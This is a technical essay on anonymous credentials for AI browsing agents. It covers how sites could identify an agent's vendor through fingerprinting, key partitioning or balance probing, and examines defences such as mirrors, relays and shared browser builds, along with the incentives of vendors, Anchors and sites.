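Cryptographers have mostly tried to deter people from sharing credentials by making them give up something else of value. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed credentials that all depend on one secret, so that anyone who lends one credential lends all of them. In 2024, Betül Durak and colleagues applied a similar idea to single-use tokens, binding each token to a secret that its owner wouldn't want to give away. Another method, used in direct anonymous attestation, keeps the secret in a security chip so that the owner can't copy it.

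None of these methods stops an owner who keeps the secret and rents out its use. The buyer forwards the site's challenge, the owner's device computes the proof, and the buyer sends it on. The site receives the same valid proof it would get if the owner were using the credential directly.

They also fit agents badly, because a person who delegates a task is lending a credential on purpose. If the agent runs on its vendor's servers and the credential depends on a secret that also protects the person's bank account, the person has to trust the vendor with the account too. The person's phone could compute the proofs instead, but it would have to stay connected while the agent worked.

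ACT is a weaker deterrent to lending. All copies of a credential draw on the same balance, so a borrower who behaves badly uses up the lender's allowance. That deters people who use the site, but someone who never visits the washing-machine shop loses nothing by selling an Endorsement to a person who wants to attack it. Most people never visit most sites, so the supply of Endorsements for sale could be large, limited only by the Anchors' rationing.

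### Scoring Anchors without tracing visitors

Mozilla suggests giving each Anchor an abuse score, which would let sites drop careless Anchors and would give the others a reason to be strict. But the score is hard to compute when no site knows which Anchor endorsed an attacker.

Private aggregation can avoid this by computing a total from many reports without letting anyone read any individual report. The best-known system for it is Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017. Each report is a list of numbers, which the client splits into two random-looking shares, one for each of two separate servers.

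Suppose a shop accepts a bank, an email provider and an AI vendor as Anchors, in that order. A report of 0, 1, 0 means the email provider endorsed the visitor. The client picks random digits for server A, then chooses server B's digits so that the last digit of each pair's sum matches the report. In this example, three visits led to abuse.

| Anchor behind the visit | Server A sees | Server B sees | Sum (last digits) |
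|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 7, 3, 5 | 3, 8, 5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Email provider | 2, 9, 4 | 8, 2, 6 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Bank | 6, 1, 8 | 5, 9, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Total | 5, 3, 7 | 6, 9, 3 | 1, 2, 0 |

Each server publishes only its own total. Adding the two totals gives one abusive visit for the bank, two for the email provider and none for the vendor. Neither server's records reveal anything about an individual visit, because the digits in them are random. But if the servers shared their records, they could read every report.

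A cheating client might try to report 0, −5, 0 to improve the email provider's score. Prio prevents this by having the client prove to the servers that its report has the right form, without revealing the report. But a report can have the right form and still be false. An attacker whom the email provider endorsed could report 1, 0, 0 and blame the bank.

To rule this out, MoLE would need to tie the report to the actual Endorsement. This is hard because the abuse happens later, when the visitor shows a credential that reveals nothing about the Anchor. One possible design would hide the Anchor's identity inside the credential. The client would send an encrypted report with each request and prove that it matched the credential. The shop would forward only the reports from visits it judged abusive. This would add another proof to every request.

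Schlesinger and colleagues have not specified such a design. In their July architecture, the section on Anchor feedback contains only a note to discuss Prio and related IETF work, although elsewhere they rely on this feedback to help sites try new Anchors.

To produce a usable score, the servers would have to count all redemptions for each Anchor as well as the abusive ones. Forty abusive visits matter little for an Anchor whose clients redeemed 90,000 Endorsements, but a great deal for one whose clients redeemed 200.

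Several other questions are open:

- The servers need a minimum number of reports before they release a total, because the total of one report is that report. A site could defeat the minimum by mixing one real visit with 99 of its own, unless the servers can detect this or add random noise to the result.
- Someone has to define abuse. A shop could mark every price-comparison agent as abusive and damage the score of the Anchor that endorses them.
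- Someone has to choose and pay for two servers that sites and vendors both believe won't collude.
- A bad score shows an Anchor that it has a problem but not which accounts are responsible. It could tighten its rules and see whether the score improves.

For a vendor that runs its own Anchor, the score would work much like a public reputation. If 2% of the credentials that began with OpenAI's Endorsements ended in abuse, sites could see that and complain to OpenAI without being able to recognise any of its agents. But the count of redemptions would also reveal each vendor's share of the crowd, *f*, which determines whether altering a page for everyone is worthwhile. The servers could avoid giving sites a precise value for *f* by publishing only the rate of abuse for each Anchor, not the counts.

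## How a site can still work out the vendor

An anonymous credential protects an agent from targeted content only if nothing else about the visit reveals the vendor, and the credential can't ensure that. Schlesinger and colleagues' MoLE architecture leaves the client software to hide anything distinctive about the content, timing and rate of its requests. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a site may still identify bots by IP address or by fingerprinting (recognising software by its technical traits). A site can also manipulate the credential system, for example by giving some visitors different keys from others.

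### What a visit gives away

If the washing-machine agent connects from a data centre whose IP addresses OpenAI has published, the shop can identify the vendor, and the credential hides only the customer. Vendors publish these addresses so that sites can tell their agents from impostors. According to *A Whole New World*, some vendors, including OpenAI, have also published their agents' fingerprints. An agent running on the customer's computer uses the customer's home IP address, which doesn't identify the vendor.

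The connection and the browser provide more clues. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports in order of preference, then sends headers describing itself. Once the page has loaded, a script can read the screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

Sites can identify some agents in other ways. If an agent runs as a browser extension, a page can check for that extension. If it writes text, the text may show which model it uses. *A Whole New World* describes LLMmap, a technique that sends an application chosen questions and identifies its model from the answers. A shop with a chat window could try the same thing on a visiting agent.

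A shop can adjust the first page it sends using only the visitor's address, connection and headers. For later pages, it can also use the visitor's behavior so far. It could therefore show every visitor an ordinary front page, study how each one handles it, and change the price on the product page accordingly.

### How well researchers can tell agents apart

Two studies from 2026 measured how much these clues reveal. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each through seven pages of a website built to record every visit. Three used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other three were the open-source agents AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers also recorded 30 people and three conventional crawlers, then trained a classifier to identify each visitor.

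| Clues available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 77% |
| Headers | 82% |
| Timing of requests over the whole visit | 86% |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movements (crawlers excluded) | 100% |

The first two averages overstate how easy the large vendors were to identify. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost the same connection settings and headers, and the classifier never identified Gemini correctly from either. The open-source agents and crawlers, which were easier to recognise, raised the averages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the three commercial agents may share infrastructure. The similarity may also have come from the experiment, since developers who use such models through a programming interface often supply the browser themselves. If so, the result is weak evidence about the browsers that vendors run in their own data centres.

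Behaviour separated all three. Gemini worked slowly and steadily, for example, while ChatGPT sent bursts of requests between long pauses. But the classifier needed time to see such patterns. After three requests, using all the clues together, its F1 score was just above 0.6. (An F1 score combines how often the classifier's answers are right with how many of each agent's visits it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

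*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, most of them in the form customers use. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. The agents that ran in the cloud had distinctive settings. ChatGPT's agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. It pasted text with Ctrl+V even when it reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Manus, an agent owned by Meta, reported six cores and no fonts.

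Agents running on the user's own computer were harder to tell apart by their browser fingerprints. On a Mac, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude's Chrome extension and Browser Use all had the same fingerprint, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. Its F1 score for the seven agents was 0.80 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with behaviour alone and 1 with both.

These scores are probably close to the best a site could do. Both studies tested their classifiers only on kinds of visitor included in the training data, whereas a real site also gets visits from unfamiliar agents and new versions. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, but stayed above 0.93 with browser fingerprints added. Neither study tested agents that were trying to look alike.

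Free tools seem to do much worse. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The exception was Manus, which identifies itself. A small shop may therefore be unable to recognise agents this way today, but a bot-detection company could probably build something close to the researchers' classifiers.

### How much an imperfect fingerprint reveals

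A fingerprint doesn't have to be reliable to undo much of a credential's protection. Suppose one vendor's agents make 10% of the visits from a crowd, and the shop has a test that flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 visits, the test flags 90 of the vendor's 100 and 45 of the other 900. A flagged visitor is therefore the vendor's with a probability of two thirds:

90 / (90 + 45) = 2/3

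Without the test, the shop benefits from altering the page only if it gains more than nine times as much from reaching the vendor's agent as it loses from reaching anyone else. If it alters the page only for flagged visitors, it benefits when the gain is more than half the loss.

Reducing false alarms helps the shop more than catching the last few agents. If the test caught all 100 of the vendor's agents, the probability that a flagged visitor was one of them would rise only to 69%. If it still caught 90 but wrongly flagged just 0.5% of the others, that probability would be 95%. A small vendor's agents are harder to identify. If they made up 1% of the crowd, the original test would be right about a flagged visitor only 15% of the time.

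Fingerprints can also weaken the protection that agents get from sharing a crowd with people. In the earlier example of a mixed crowd, agents made 5% of visits and one vendor's agents made 3%. Suppose the shop has a test that can't tell vendors apart but flags 99% of agents and 1% of people. In 10,000 visits, it flags 495 by agents and 95 by people. The vendor's agents made 297 of those 590 flagged visits, so the vendor's share rises from 3% of all visits to about 50% of flagged ones.

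Such a test is realistic. Wang and colleagues found that people typed more slowly and unevenly than any of the agents and moved the mouse continuously, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

### Keys and lists that sort visitors

A site can also work out the vendor from the credential system without breaking its cryptography. As with Privacy Pass tokens, a key given to only one agent identifies that agent.

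Two keys are enough to recognise a vendor. The shop could give key A to every visitor that fetches its settings from OpenAI's published addresses, and key B to everyone else. If OpenAI's agents later came back through a service that hid their addresses, key A would still identify them. To detect this, OpenAI would have to compare its agents' keys with an outsider's, because its own agents' keys would all match.

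Issuer hiding conceals which of a site's accepted Anchors vouched for the visitor, but it has a similar weakness. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a site could vary the set of Anchors it accepts. Suppose there are eight Anchors, numbered 0 to 7, and the agent's Endorsements come from Anchor 5. The shop issues three challenges in one session, each accepting a different set of four Anchors.

| Anchors accepted | Can the agent answer? | Anchors still possible |
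|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Yes | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | No | 4, 5 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | Yes | 5 |

Each answer halves the possibilities, so three answers can single out one of eight Anchors, and ten can single out one of about a thousand. If Anchor 5 is the vendor's own, the shop now knows the vendor. The attack works only if the agent has a spare Endorsement for each challenge it can answer and keeps responding. A shop that wants to detect only one vendor could use a single challenge that leaves out that vendor's Anchor, though visitors without any Endorsement would also fail it.

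In the MoLE protocols draft, Schlesinger and colleagues list two more ways to misuse the set. A site could pad it with invented Anchors. An agent would then appear to be hidden among the clients of 20 organisations when only one of them was real. A site could also show each visitor the accepted keys in a different order. The proof matches keys by their position in the list, so it is valid only for the order that the visitor received, and the site can use that order to recognise the visitor.

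Short validity periods also shrink the crowd. An Endorsement is valid for one epoch, and a site has to remember used nullifiers only until the epoch ends, so short epochs save storage. But if 24,000 clients collect Endorsements evenly over a day, a day-long epoch hides each one among 24,000 and an hour-long epoch among 1,000. The mix of vendors may also change from one epoch to the next. If one vendor's customers are mostly in Europe, its share of the crowd will be highest during the European day.

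### Leaks from timing and repeated tests

Even when every visitor sees the same keys, a site can learn something from how quickly a client answers. A client that already has a credential can present it at once, while one that doesn't must first redeem an Endorsement. If a credential appears just after a redemption finishes, the two probably belong to the same client. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that the Moderator can slow down a redemption to make the match clearer. They suggest that a client should not present a new credential if getting it took too long, but an agent that holds back may lose access to the page.

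This timing leak lets a site link two visits that should have been unlinkable. The leak doesn't reveal the vendor, but the site can then combine weak clues from each visit.

A credential's balance is hidden, and each test gives the site only a yes or a no, but repeated tests can reveal more. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a Moderator that gives every client a different whole number as its balance. The test checks whether the balance is greater than zero, and each update subtracts one. Suppose the shop gave the washing-machine agent a balance of 37. When the agent returns, the shop repeats the test until the agent fails. The agent passes 37 times, so the shop knows which agent it is.

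A shop that could choose a new threshold each time would need far fewer questions. It could find any number from 1 to 1,024 in ten questions by asking whether the number was above 512, then above 256 or 768 depending on the answer, and so on. One question is enough to pick out a vendor whose agents started with a larger balance, as in the earlier ACT example. The shop could give that balance to visitors from the vendor's known addresses and recognise them later, wherever they connected from.

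Schlesinger and colleagues advise clients to limit how many times they present a credential in a *context*, which covers everything a site can already connect, including links the visitor follows to other sites. If an agent answers at most three yes-or-no questions, a site can sort visitors into no more than eight groups. But an agent that opens 50 product pages may have to show its credential 50 times, so a cap of three would stop it from working.

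Refusing unusual prices and tests may suit agents better. With ACT, an agent knows its balance, so it could also check that it started with the published amount. Its answers would then depend mostly on what it had already spent or lost in penalties. Those answers could still distinguish a heavy user, but the shop could no longer mark an agent with an unusual starting balance and recognize it later.

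### Checking that everyone sees the same thing

Most of these attacks fail if clients can confirm that a site gives everyone the same keys, Anchor list and starting balance. Davidson (2023), in *Key Consistency and Discovery*, surveys ways to do this for keys:

- A client can get the site's keys from a shared cache, or mirror, that serves one copy to everyone. A dishonest mirror could still help the site, so it is safer to compare several.
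- It can fetch the keys a second time through an anonymity network such as Tor, where the site can't tell who is asking.
- It can look them up in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This helps only if somebody checks. Web browsers have a similar log for website certificates, and Davidson notes that most software chose not to verify a certificate's log entry before accepting it.

*Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors* (Beurdouche, 2023) specifies a protocol for fetching the mirrored copies. An agent could use it to compare a shop's accepted Anchors, as well as its keys, with them and refuse any challenge that didn't match.

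Checking that all clients have the same key directory isn't always enough. A site could list 10,000 keys in it and assign each client a different one. An IETF draft on a related check concludes that allowing unlimited keys makes the comparison meaningless, so clients have to limit how many keys they accept. They also have to require a minimum lifetime for each key, or a site could sort clients by when they fetched the key. Invented Anchors would pass the comparison too, since every client would see the same ones. Someone has to confirm that each Anchor exists and has clients of its own.

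None of this is a finished standard. *Key Consistency and Discovery* expired in January 2024, and the mirror protocol expired in August 2024, according to its IETF document history. Schlesinger and colleagues name mirrors as one option for MoLE, but their protocols draft still lists how to audit consistency as an open question.

### Hiding the address and the browser

An agent can hide its address by sending its requests through a relay. *Key Consistency Double Check* (Schwartz, 2022) explains that Oblivious HTTP, an IETF standard, splits the work so that no single party learns both who sent a request and what it contains.

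1. The agent encrypts its request with the public key of a gateway and sends it to a relay.
2. The relay sees the agent's address but can't read the request. It passes the request on to the gateway.
3. The gateway decrypts the request but sees only the relay's address. It forwards the request to the shop, and the reply returns the same way.

The relay and the gateway must not collude, and the gateway must use the same key for every client, or it could mark clients in the way described above. The relay also needs to carry traffic from several vendors' agents. If only OpenAI's agents used it, a site could identify OpenAI from the relay's address.

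Oblivious HTTP suits self-contained requests better than a long shop visit that involves logins and scripts. For such a visit, an agent could use an ordinary proxy, which needs no cooperation from the shop. But a proxy that passes on the browser's encrypted connection also passes on its fingerprint. Oblivious HTTP avoids this because the agent's own encrypted connection ends before it reaches the shop, although the headers inside the request can still identify the browser.

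Sites often distrust addresses that many visitors share. Rescorla and Barnes note that the credential lets a site treat an authenticated bot differently from an unauthenticated visitor at the same address, so the site needn't penalise an agent behind a relay for what other visitors at that address do.

To hide the browser, vendors would have to agree on one standard build, with the same version, screen size, fonts and headers for all their agents. The two studies suggest this could work, since the classifiers did badly whenever several agents had nearly the same browser. Vendors would also have to install each update at the same time, because the first to upgrade would stand out.

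Behaviour is the hardest thing to standardise. Vendors could make every agent type, scroll and click in the same way by sharing the software that carries out a model's instructions. But the models would still make different decisions and take different amounts of time to make them. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, four of the six agents always skipped the last exercise, and only two clicked a button that appeared when the pointer moved over a panel.

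### What a vendor could do from its own data centres

A vendor that runs its agents in its own data centres controls every browser they use and can change them all quickly. But those agents share the vendor's IP addresses and run on similar machines, which makes them easy to recognise as a group.

| Defence | Could the vendor adopt it alone? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare keys and Anchor lists with mirrors | Yes, if independent mirrors exist | Doesn't detect invented Anchors |
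| Cap presentations and refuse unusual tests | Yes | May cost the agent access |
| Wait for a minimum crowd size | No | Needs other vendors' numbers |
| Send requests through a relay | No, it must share the relay | Leaves behaviour visible |
| Use a standard browser build | No | Leaves behaviour visible |
| Fetch pages without running scripts | Yes | Fails on sites that need scripts |

The minimum crowd size suits a browser maker better than an agent vendor, because the vendor can count only its own agents. Even if it counted a million credentials, it would not know whether the crowd included any other vendor's agents, so an Anchor or an independent body would have to publish the numbers.

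If the vendor uses a relay, it gives up the addresses by which many sites now recognise its agents. It would lose access to some of those sites until they accept anonymous credentials. To avoid this, it could use its own addresses at sites that require the vendor's name and the relay everywhere else.

A vendor might try to copy an ordinary person's browser instead of agreeing on a standard build, but an incomplete copy can make its agent stand out more. In Kang and colleagues' test, Browser Use omitted the label that marks an automated browser from one header but kept it in another, and 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that no real browser would send.

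An agent that only needs to read can reveal less by fetching pages without running their scripts, because the site then can't measure its screen or track its mouse. The conventional crawlers in Kang and colleagues' study worked this way and left no record of typing or mouse movements. Their connections and headers still identified them almost perfectly, because each used different software. Several vendors could avoid this by sharing one simple fetching program and one relay, and by sending requests at a fixed pace. The site would then see little more than which pages the agent opened and in what order.

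If the agent didn't run scripts, the site could still tell it from a person, because people's browsers do run them. The agent would therefore be hidden only among other agents. It also couldn't read a price that a script loads or, at many shops, add a washing machine to the basket. Those tasks would need a full browser, which would let the site observe the agent's behaviour again.

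## Who would vouch, and who would take part

A site accepts an anonymous credential because it trusts whoever vouched for the holder. Someone still has to take on that role for AI agents, and the choice of who does affects how many credentials a cheater can collect and how many others an honest agent can hide among. Vendors and sites also need a reason to take part, since nobody can make them.

### Six candidates

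| Who vouches | What it checks | What is scarce | Crowd the agent hides in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The device and its software are genuine | Approved hardware | Owners of that maker's devices |
| Agent vendor | The customer's account or payment | Accounts in good standing | The vendor's own customers, unless the site also accepts other Anchors and can't tell them apart |
| Content delivery network | Whatever it asks of bots that register | Registrations | All bots registered with the network |
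| Independent body | Published criteria, such as being a registered company | Companies, or the money for a fee | Every agent that met the same criteria |
| Paid service, such as a VPN | The customer has paid | Money | The service's subscribers |
| Individual person | The person holds an identity document | People | Everyone with such a document, and their agents |

Device makers have the most experience of vouching, through Apple's Private Access Tokens, but their checks don't fit an agent that runs in its vendor's data centre. The customer's phone isn't involved when the agent visits a site, and a check on the vendor's server would show only that the server is genuine.

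A content delivery network stands in front of many sites, so one registration could get a bot into all of them. Rescorla and Barnes think this could work for a large network but not for a small site acting as its own Anchor, because bots wouldn't bother to register there. Before any anonymous design existed for bots, some people at the IETF were concerned that bot authentication would push sites towards the few services able to provide it, according to the minutes of a July 2025 meeting (*webbotauth*, 2025).

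Independent bodies could work like certificate authorities, the organisations that confirm who controls a website so that browsers can connect to it securely. A small number of these authorities serve millions of sites. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that several Anchors could follow the same published criteria, so an agent could choose any of them. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) calls the certificate system the closest precedent for holding parties accountable through governance, since authorities that break the rules face consequences. The precedent is limited, however, because an anonymous Endorsement names nobody. A certificate names a website, so the site's owner can spot one that an authority gave to an impostor, but an auditor checking Endorsements would have to inspect the Anchor's own records.

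Several companies already sell services that check agents, under names such as "Know Your Agent". *AI Identity* finds that these products use incompatible formats and rely on different root keys. If every shop accepted a different service, an agent would need many credentials and would have few others to hide among at each shop. Rescorla and Barnes think the worst outcome would be bots repeatedly needing credentials from yet another Anchor. The simplest way to avoid this is to have few Anchors, but that gives each of them more power.

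Mozilla favours signals such as paid subscriptions because they cost an attacker as much as an honest user. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites the same fact as a weakness. Who is right depends on how many identities an attack needs. If a subscription costs $5 a month, an honest user pays $5, while an attacker who wants a thousand identities pays $5,000.

### A person behind every client

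Porcelli, an independent researcher, proposes that some sites admit only clients that a person vouches for. The proposal, last revised on 31 October 2026, relies on an EU law that requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official identity data, which is unique to each person within a member state.

Porcelli puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites. If sites asked the wallet for this data directly, each would have to register with the authorities, and sites could recognise the same data from one visit to the next.

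1. Once in each period, the person's browser asks the issuer for tokens. The wallet shows that it holds valid identity data, without giving the person's name, and supplies a pseudonym that it uses only with this issuer.
2. The issuer checks the data and blindly signs up to *k* tokens for that pseudonym, using the blind RSA version of Privacy Pass.
3. The browser spends one token when it arrives at a site. The site checks the token with the issuer's public key and opens a session, which it tracks with a cookie. The visitor can then open pages without further tokens, up to the site's rate limit.

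Crawlers that sign with Web Bot Auth can use a separate entrance if the site allows it. Publishers also get a blind-signed badge for their domain, which shows readers that a person vouches for the site.

The washing-machine agent could spend its user's tokens, and the shop couldn't tell from them that an agent was visiting, let alone which vendor's. This would hide the vendor among people as well as other agents. However, the cookie connects every page the agent opens in a session, so a shop could try to work out the vendor from how the agent behaves across 50 pages.

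One person can appear to be several separate visitors to a site, up to the sum of the *k* values of the issuers the site accepts. Suppose a shop accepts one issuer, which gives each person 20 tokens a month, and the shop allows 100 pages in each one-hour session. A person and their agents could then open at most 2,000 pages there in a month.

Porcelli reports no experiment or working system. The evaluation is an argument about which of five properties, including unlinkability and the limit on identities, survive seven kinds of adversary. It identifies several weaknesses:

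- Today's wallets let users delete a pseudonym and create another. A person can therefore collect *k* tokens repeatedly, and the limit above holds only for each pseudonym.
- A dishonest issuer can sign tokens for machines until sites stop accepting its key.
- A state that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, can learn who holds tokens, though not where they spend them. It can also stop a person from getting more by revoking their identity data.
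- People can rent out their tokens. Porcelli points to Idena, a system that tested whether its users were human. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts, and most of the hidden pools of accounts belonged to operators who at best paid participants for their keys.

The design also excludes anyone without a wallet that holds EU identity data. If issuers are national, a token reveals its holder's country.

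Porcelli hopes to replace the issuer eventually with a zero-knowledge proof and give each person one pseudonym per site for a limited period. A site could then refuse an abusive visitor for the rest of that period without learning who it was. The site could also link the visitor's sessions during the period, although Porcelli's definition of unlinkability rules this out. If the visitor were an agent, linking its sessions would give the site more time to work out the vendor from the agent's behaviour.

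### The fear of gatekeepers

Whoever vouches for visitors can also refuse to, and fear of such refusals helped to end Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal from 2023. Wiser (2023) explained in *Intent to Prototype* that a web page would request a token showing that an attester, usually the maker of the operating system, trusted the software and device in use. Google wanted to give sites a way to detect fraud that was more private than fingerprinting.

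Rescorla, who later co-wrote Anonymous Bot Authentication, explained in Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* that a token does little against fraud if it shows only that a device is genuine, because one such device can produce tokens for many browsers running elsewhere. Limiting the tokens from each device would help, but it wouldn't stop someone from cheating in an online game with a modified browser. To prevent that, the token has to identify the browser and show that it hasn't been modified. Sites would then keep lists of browsers they trust, and anyone who built a new one would be locked out. Sites could also use such tokens to refuse visitors who block ads.

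Google gave up the proposal in November 2023, but Apple's Private Access Tokens remained in use. Mozilla objects that these tokens show a site that the manufacturer controls the user's device, and that Apple's design can't admit other sources of scarcity without weakening privacy. Rescorla called this kind of attestation "bad, but not as bad". *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes the journalist Thomas Claburn, who found Apple's system arguably less worrying because far fewer people use Safari than Chrome. Market share matters because a shop would lose sales by requiring a token that most of its customers lack.

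Cloudflare proposes that any new method should let anyone, anywhere in the world, build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still get access to the web. If attestation by particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal, Cloudflare writes, "we should stop". It acknowledges that a system built to prove one thing can later be used to demand proof of another. For example, a token that now shows that someone solved a puzzle could later show that they have an Apple or Google account.

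Device makers would fail this test if sites accepted no other Anchors, and so would the EU wallet. An independent body that charged $100 would come closer to passing, though the fee would burden a student who had built a price-comparison agent far more than it would OpenAI. The test makes most sense when applied to all the Anchors a site accepts, taken together, since few could pass it alone.

*PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026) argues that PACT repeats the mistake of Web Environment Integrity. PACT vouches for people instead of software, but a small group would still decide who counts as legitimate. Its backers also have commercial interests in that decision. Google earns money from identifiable users, Microsoft sells identity services, and Cloudflare hosts AI agents. The article calls for many independent issuers, an accreditation process for them, and appeals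 for people they refuse. It also calls for an exception for researchers and archives, and a promise that sites will never penalise visitors without tokens.

When the article appeared, PACT had no published specification. Two weeks later, the MoLE drafts supplied much of the missing technical detail, but they let each Moderator choose its own Anchors and include no process for accreditation or appeals.

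### How the designers answer

Mozilla's main reply is that sites choose their Moderators and Moderators choose their Anchors, so a newcomer doesn't need permission from a dominant company. Mozilla accepts that this can't reverse existing centralisation. It adds that a visitor with no Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in, as people do now. This second point is weaker because CAPTCHAs no longer keep bots out, so sites will have good reason to drop them, which would leave only the login.

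Schlesinger and colleagues also argue that a company doesn't need millions of account holders to become a Moderator, because the organisation that knows the users can be separate from the one that controls access. They add that a Moderator can try less reliable Anchors because it can quickly cut off clients that misbehave.

They concede, however, that Moderators benefit from scale. A large Moderator sees more of each client's behaviour, and cutting a client off has more effect. Sharing a limit also reduces the number of requests an attacker can make. If 20 shops each run their own Moderator with a limit of 100 requests, a client with enough Endorsements can make 2,000 requests, compared with 100 if the shops share one Moderator and one limit. Nothing in the MoLE design offsets this advantage, so a shop that cares mainly about abuse will probably choose the largest Moderator it can find.

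Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which a system can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. It says no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable, and that doing so probably requires rules and someone to enforce them. It still considers decentralisation essential, but says it doesn't fully know how to build an open system of issuers.

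Its case for trying anyway is that sites already restrict access by demanding accounts and blocking shared proxies, and anonymous credentials would at least show users what a site is asking them to prove. This is persuasive if credentials replace the existing restrictions, but they could instead be added to them. Schlesinger and colleagues say that a credential may be only one of several inputs to a site's decision and doesn't entitle its holder to enter.

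### What vendors and sites gain from a name

Vendors have so far shown more interest in signing their requests than in hiding their identity. Google and OpenAI both presented use cases at the July 2025 meeting on bot authentication. Google and Microsoft, which also sell agents, helped announce PACT a year later, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

Cloudflare explains that some large operators name themselves because they value reliable access more than privacy. Naming the operator can get an agent past blocks meant for impostors, as the tests with Anthropic's fetcher suggested. A vendor also has to identify itself to get on an allow list or make deals with publishers and shops.

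Payment alone may not require a credential. Cloudflare is taking sign-ups for a Monetization Gateway, which will let sites charge for any page, dataset or tool. Visitors will pay in stablecoins, digital currencies that usually track the dollar, through an open protocol called x402. A site that wants only a fraction of a cent for each page doesn't need to know who is paying. But stablecoin payments usually appear on a public ledger, so a vendor that paid for all its agents from one account could reveal its identity.

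Cloudflare points out that a publisher can't tell from a request whether the page it serves will end up in one person's private summary or train a model for a million users. Knowing the vendor helps narrow this down and tells the publisher whom to approach about a licence.

A large publisher can use that knowledge to get a contract. A small shop has little chance of making a deal with OpenAI, and mostly wants fewer abusive requests and more customers. An anonymous credential could give it both, so small sites have more reason than large publishers to accept one. But many small sites rely on a content delivery network to check visitors, and the network would decide for them whether to accept the credential.

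### Why a large vendor may not want to share

How much a crowd protects a vendor depends on the vendor's share of agent traffic, and no vendor seems to have published that figure. The closest available numbers compare kinds of bots. *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* cites Davi Ottenheimer, who analyzed Cloudflare's public data and found that the company's 58% figure for automated traffic covers only requests for web pages. When Ottenheimer counted all requests, people made about two thirds of them. Search crawlers were the largest group of bots, and agents acting for users were the smallest.

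If that is right, a crowd of people and their agents would still be overwhelmingly human, so it would hide even a dominant vendor well. A crowd of agents alone would hide that vendor much less well.

In an agents-only crowd, the large vendor would also share its reputation with its rivals. Suppose it sends 60% of the requests, and 1% of its requests are abusive, compared with 6% of its rivals'. The site would see a combined abuse rate of 3% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%), which makes the rivals look half as abusive as they are and the large vendor three times as abusive. The large vendor would also lose the bargaining power it has when it is identifiable, because a shop that blocks it by name knows it is turning away many customers.

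A dominant vendor has a reason to hide, because its agents are the most rewarding target for altered content. But it would benefit more from having them blend in with human users than with competitors' agents.

Suppose five vendors of equal size share a crowd, and a site treats each anonymous agent according to the crowd's average rate of abuse. If a careful vendor leaves the crowd and signs with its own name, the average rises, so the others look worse and have more reason to leave too.

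| Abuse rates of the vendors still in the crowd | Average |
|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 10% | 4% |
| 2%, 3%, 4%, 10% | 4.75% |
| 3%, 4%, 10% | 5.7% |
| 4%, 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% |

At each step, the most careful vendor that is still anonymous gets better treatment by naming itself. In the end only the worst vendor is anonymous, and the site is right to distrust it. Economists call this unravelling.

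Vendors stop leaving if being named would harm them enough. In this example, the first vendor lowers its apparent abuse rate by three percentage points when it leaves. If it fears targeted content more than it values those three points, it stays, and so do the others. A strict Anchor can also keep vendors in the group, so good vetting protects anonymity as well as sites. If the Anchor expels the vendor with the 10% rate, the average falls to 2.5%, and the most careful vendor would gain only 1.5 points by leaving.

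### What a site infers from silence

If an agent presents no credential, what a site concludes from that depends on how many other agents have one. Suppose 900 of a shop's 1,000 visitors are honest, and the 100 abusive ones never carry a credential.

| Honest visitors with a credential | Visitors without one | Share of these who are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 11% |
| 90% | 190 | 53% |
| 99% | 109 | 92% |

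A visitor without a credential looks more suspicious with each row, even though nobody's behaviour changes. *PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* calls this a ratchet. Each site makes a sensible adjustment, and eventually a credential that began as a convenience becomes a requirement that nobody decided on. The article says this would harm web archives, feed readers, Tor users and researchers who scan the internet for security flaws, among others.

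Google's engineers considered a remedy for the same problem in 2023. Wiser suggested a "holdback", in which browsers would withhold the token on a fraction of visits. With a 10% holdback, a shop that refused everyone without a token would lose a tenth of its honest visitors. Wiser acknowledged that bad actors could hide among the visits held back, and that anti-fraud companies had said holdbacks would make the tokens less useful. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, replied that holdbacks would cancel what little benefit the tokens had and still not stop sites from locking out particular browsers.

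Vendors could do something similar for names by letting their agents read pages anonymously and sign only when they buy or log in. If OpenAI's agents did this by default, a shop that refused unnamed agents would lose OpenAI's customers. But the shop loses almost no business by refusing unnamed agents if every large vendor signs every request. The housing discrimination monitor, which has the most to lose from being recognised, can't change that by itself and depends on large vendors staying anonymous even when they could get better terms by signing.
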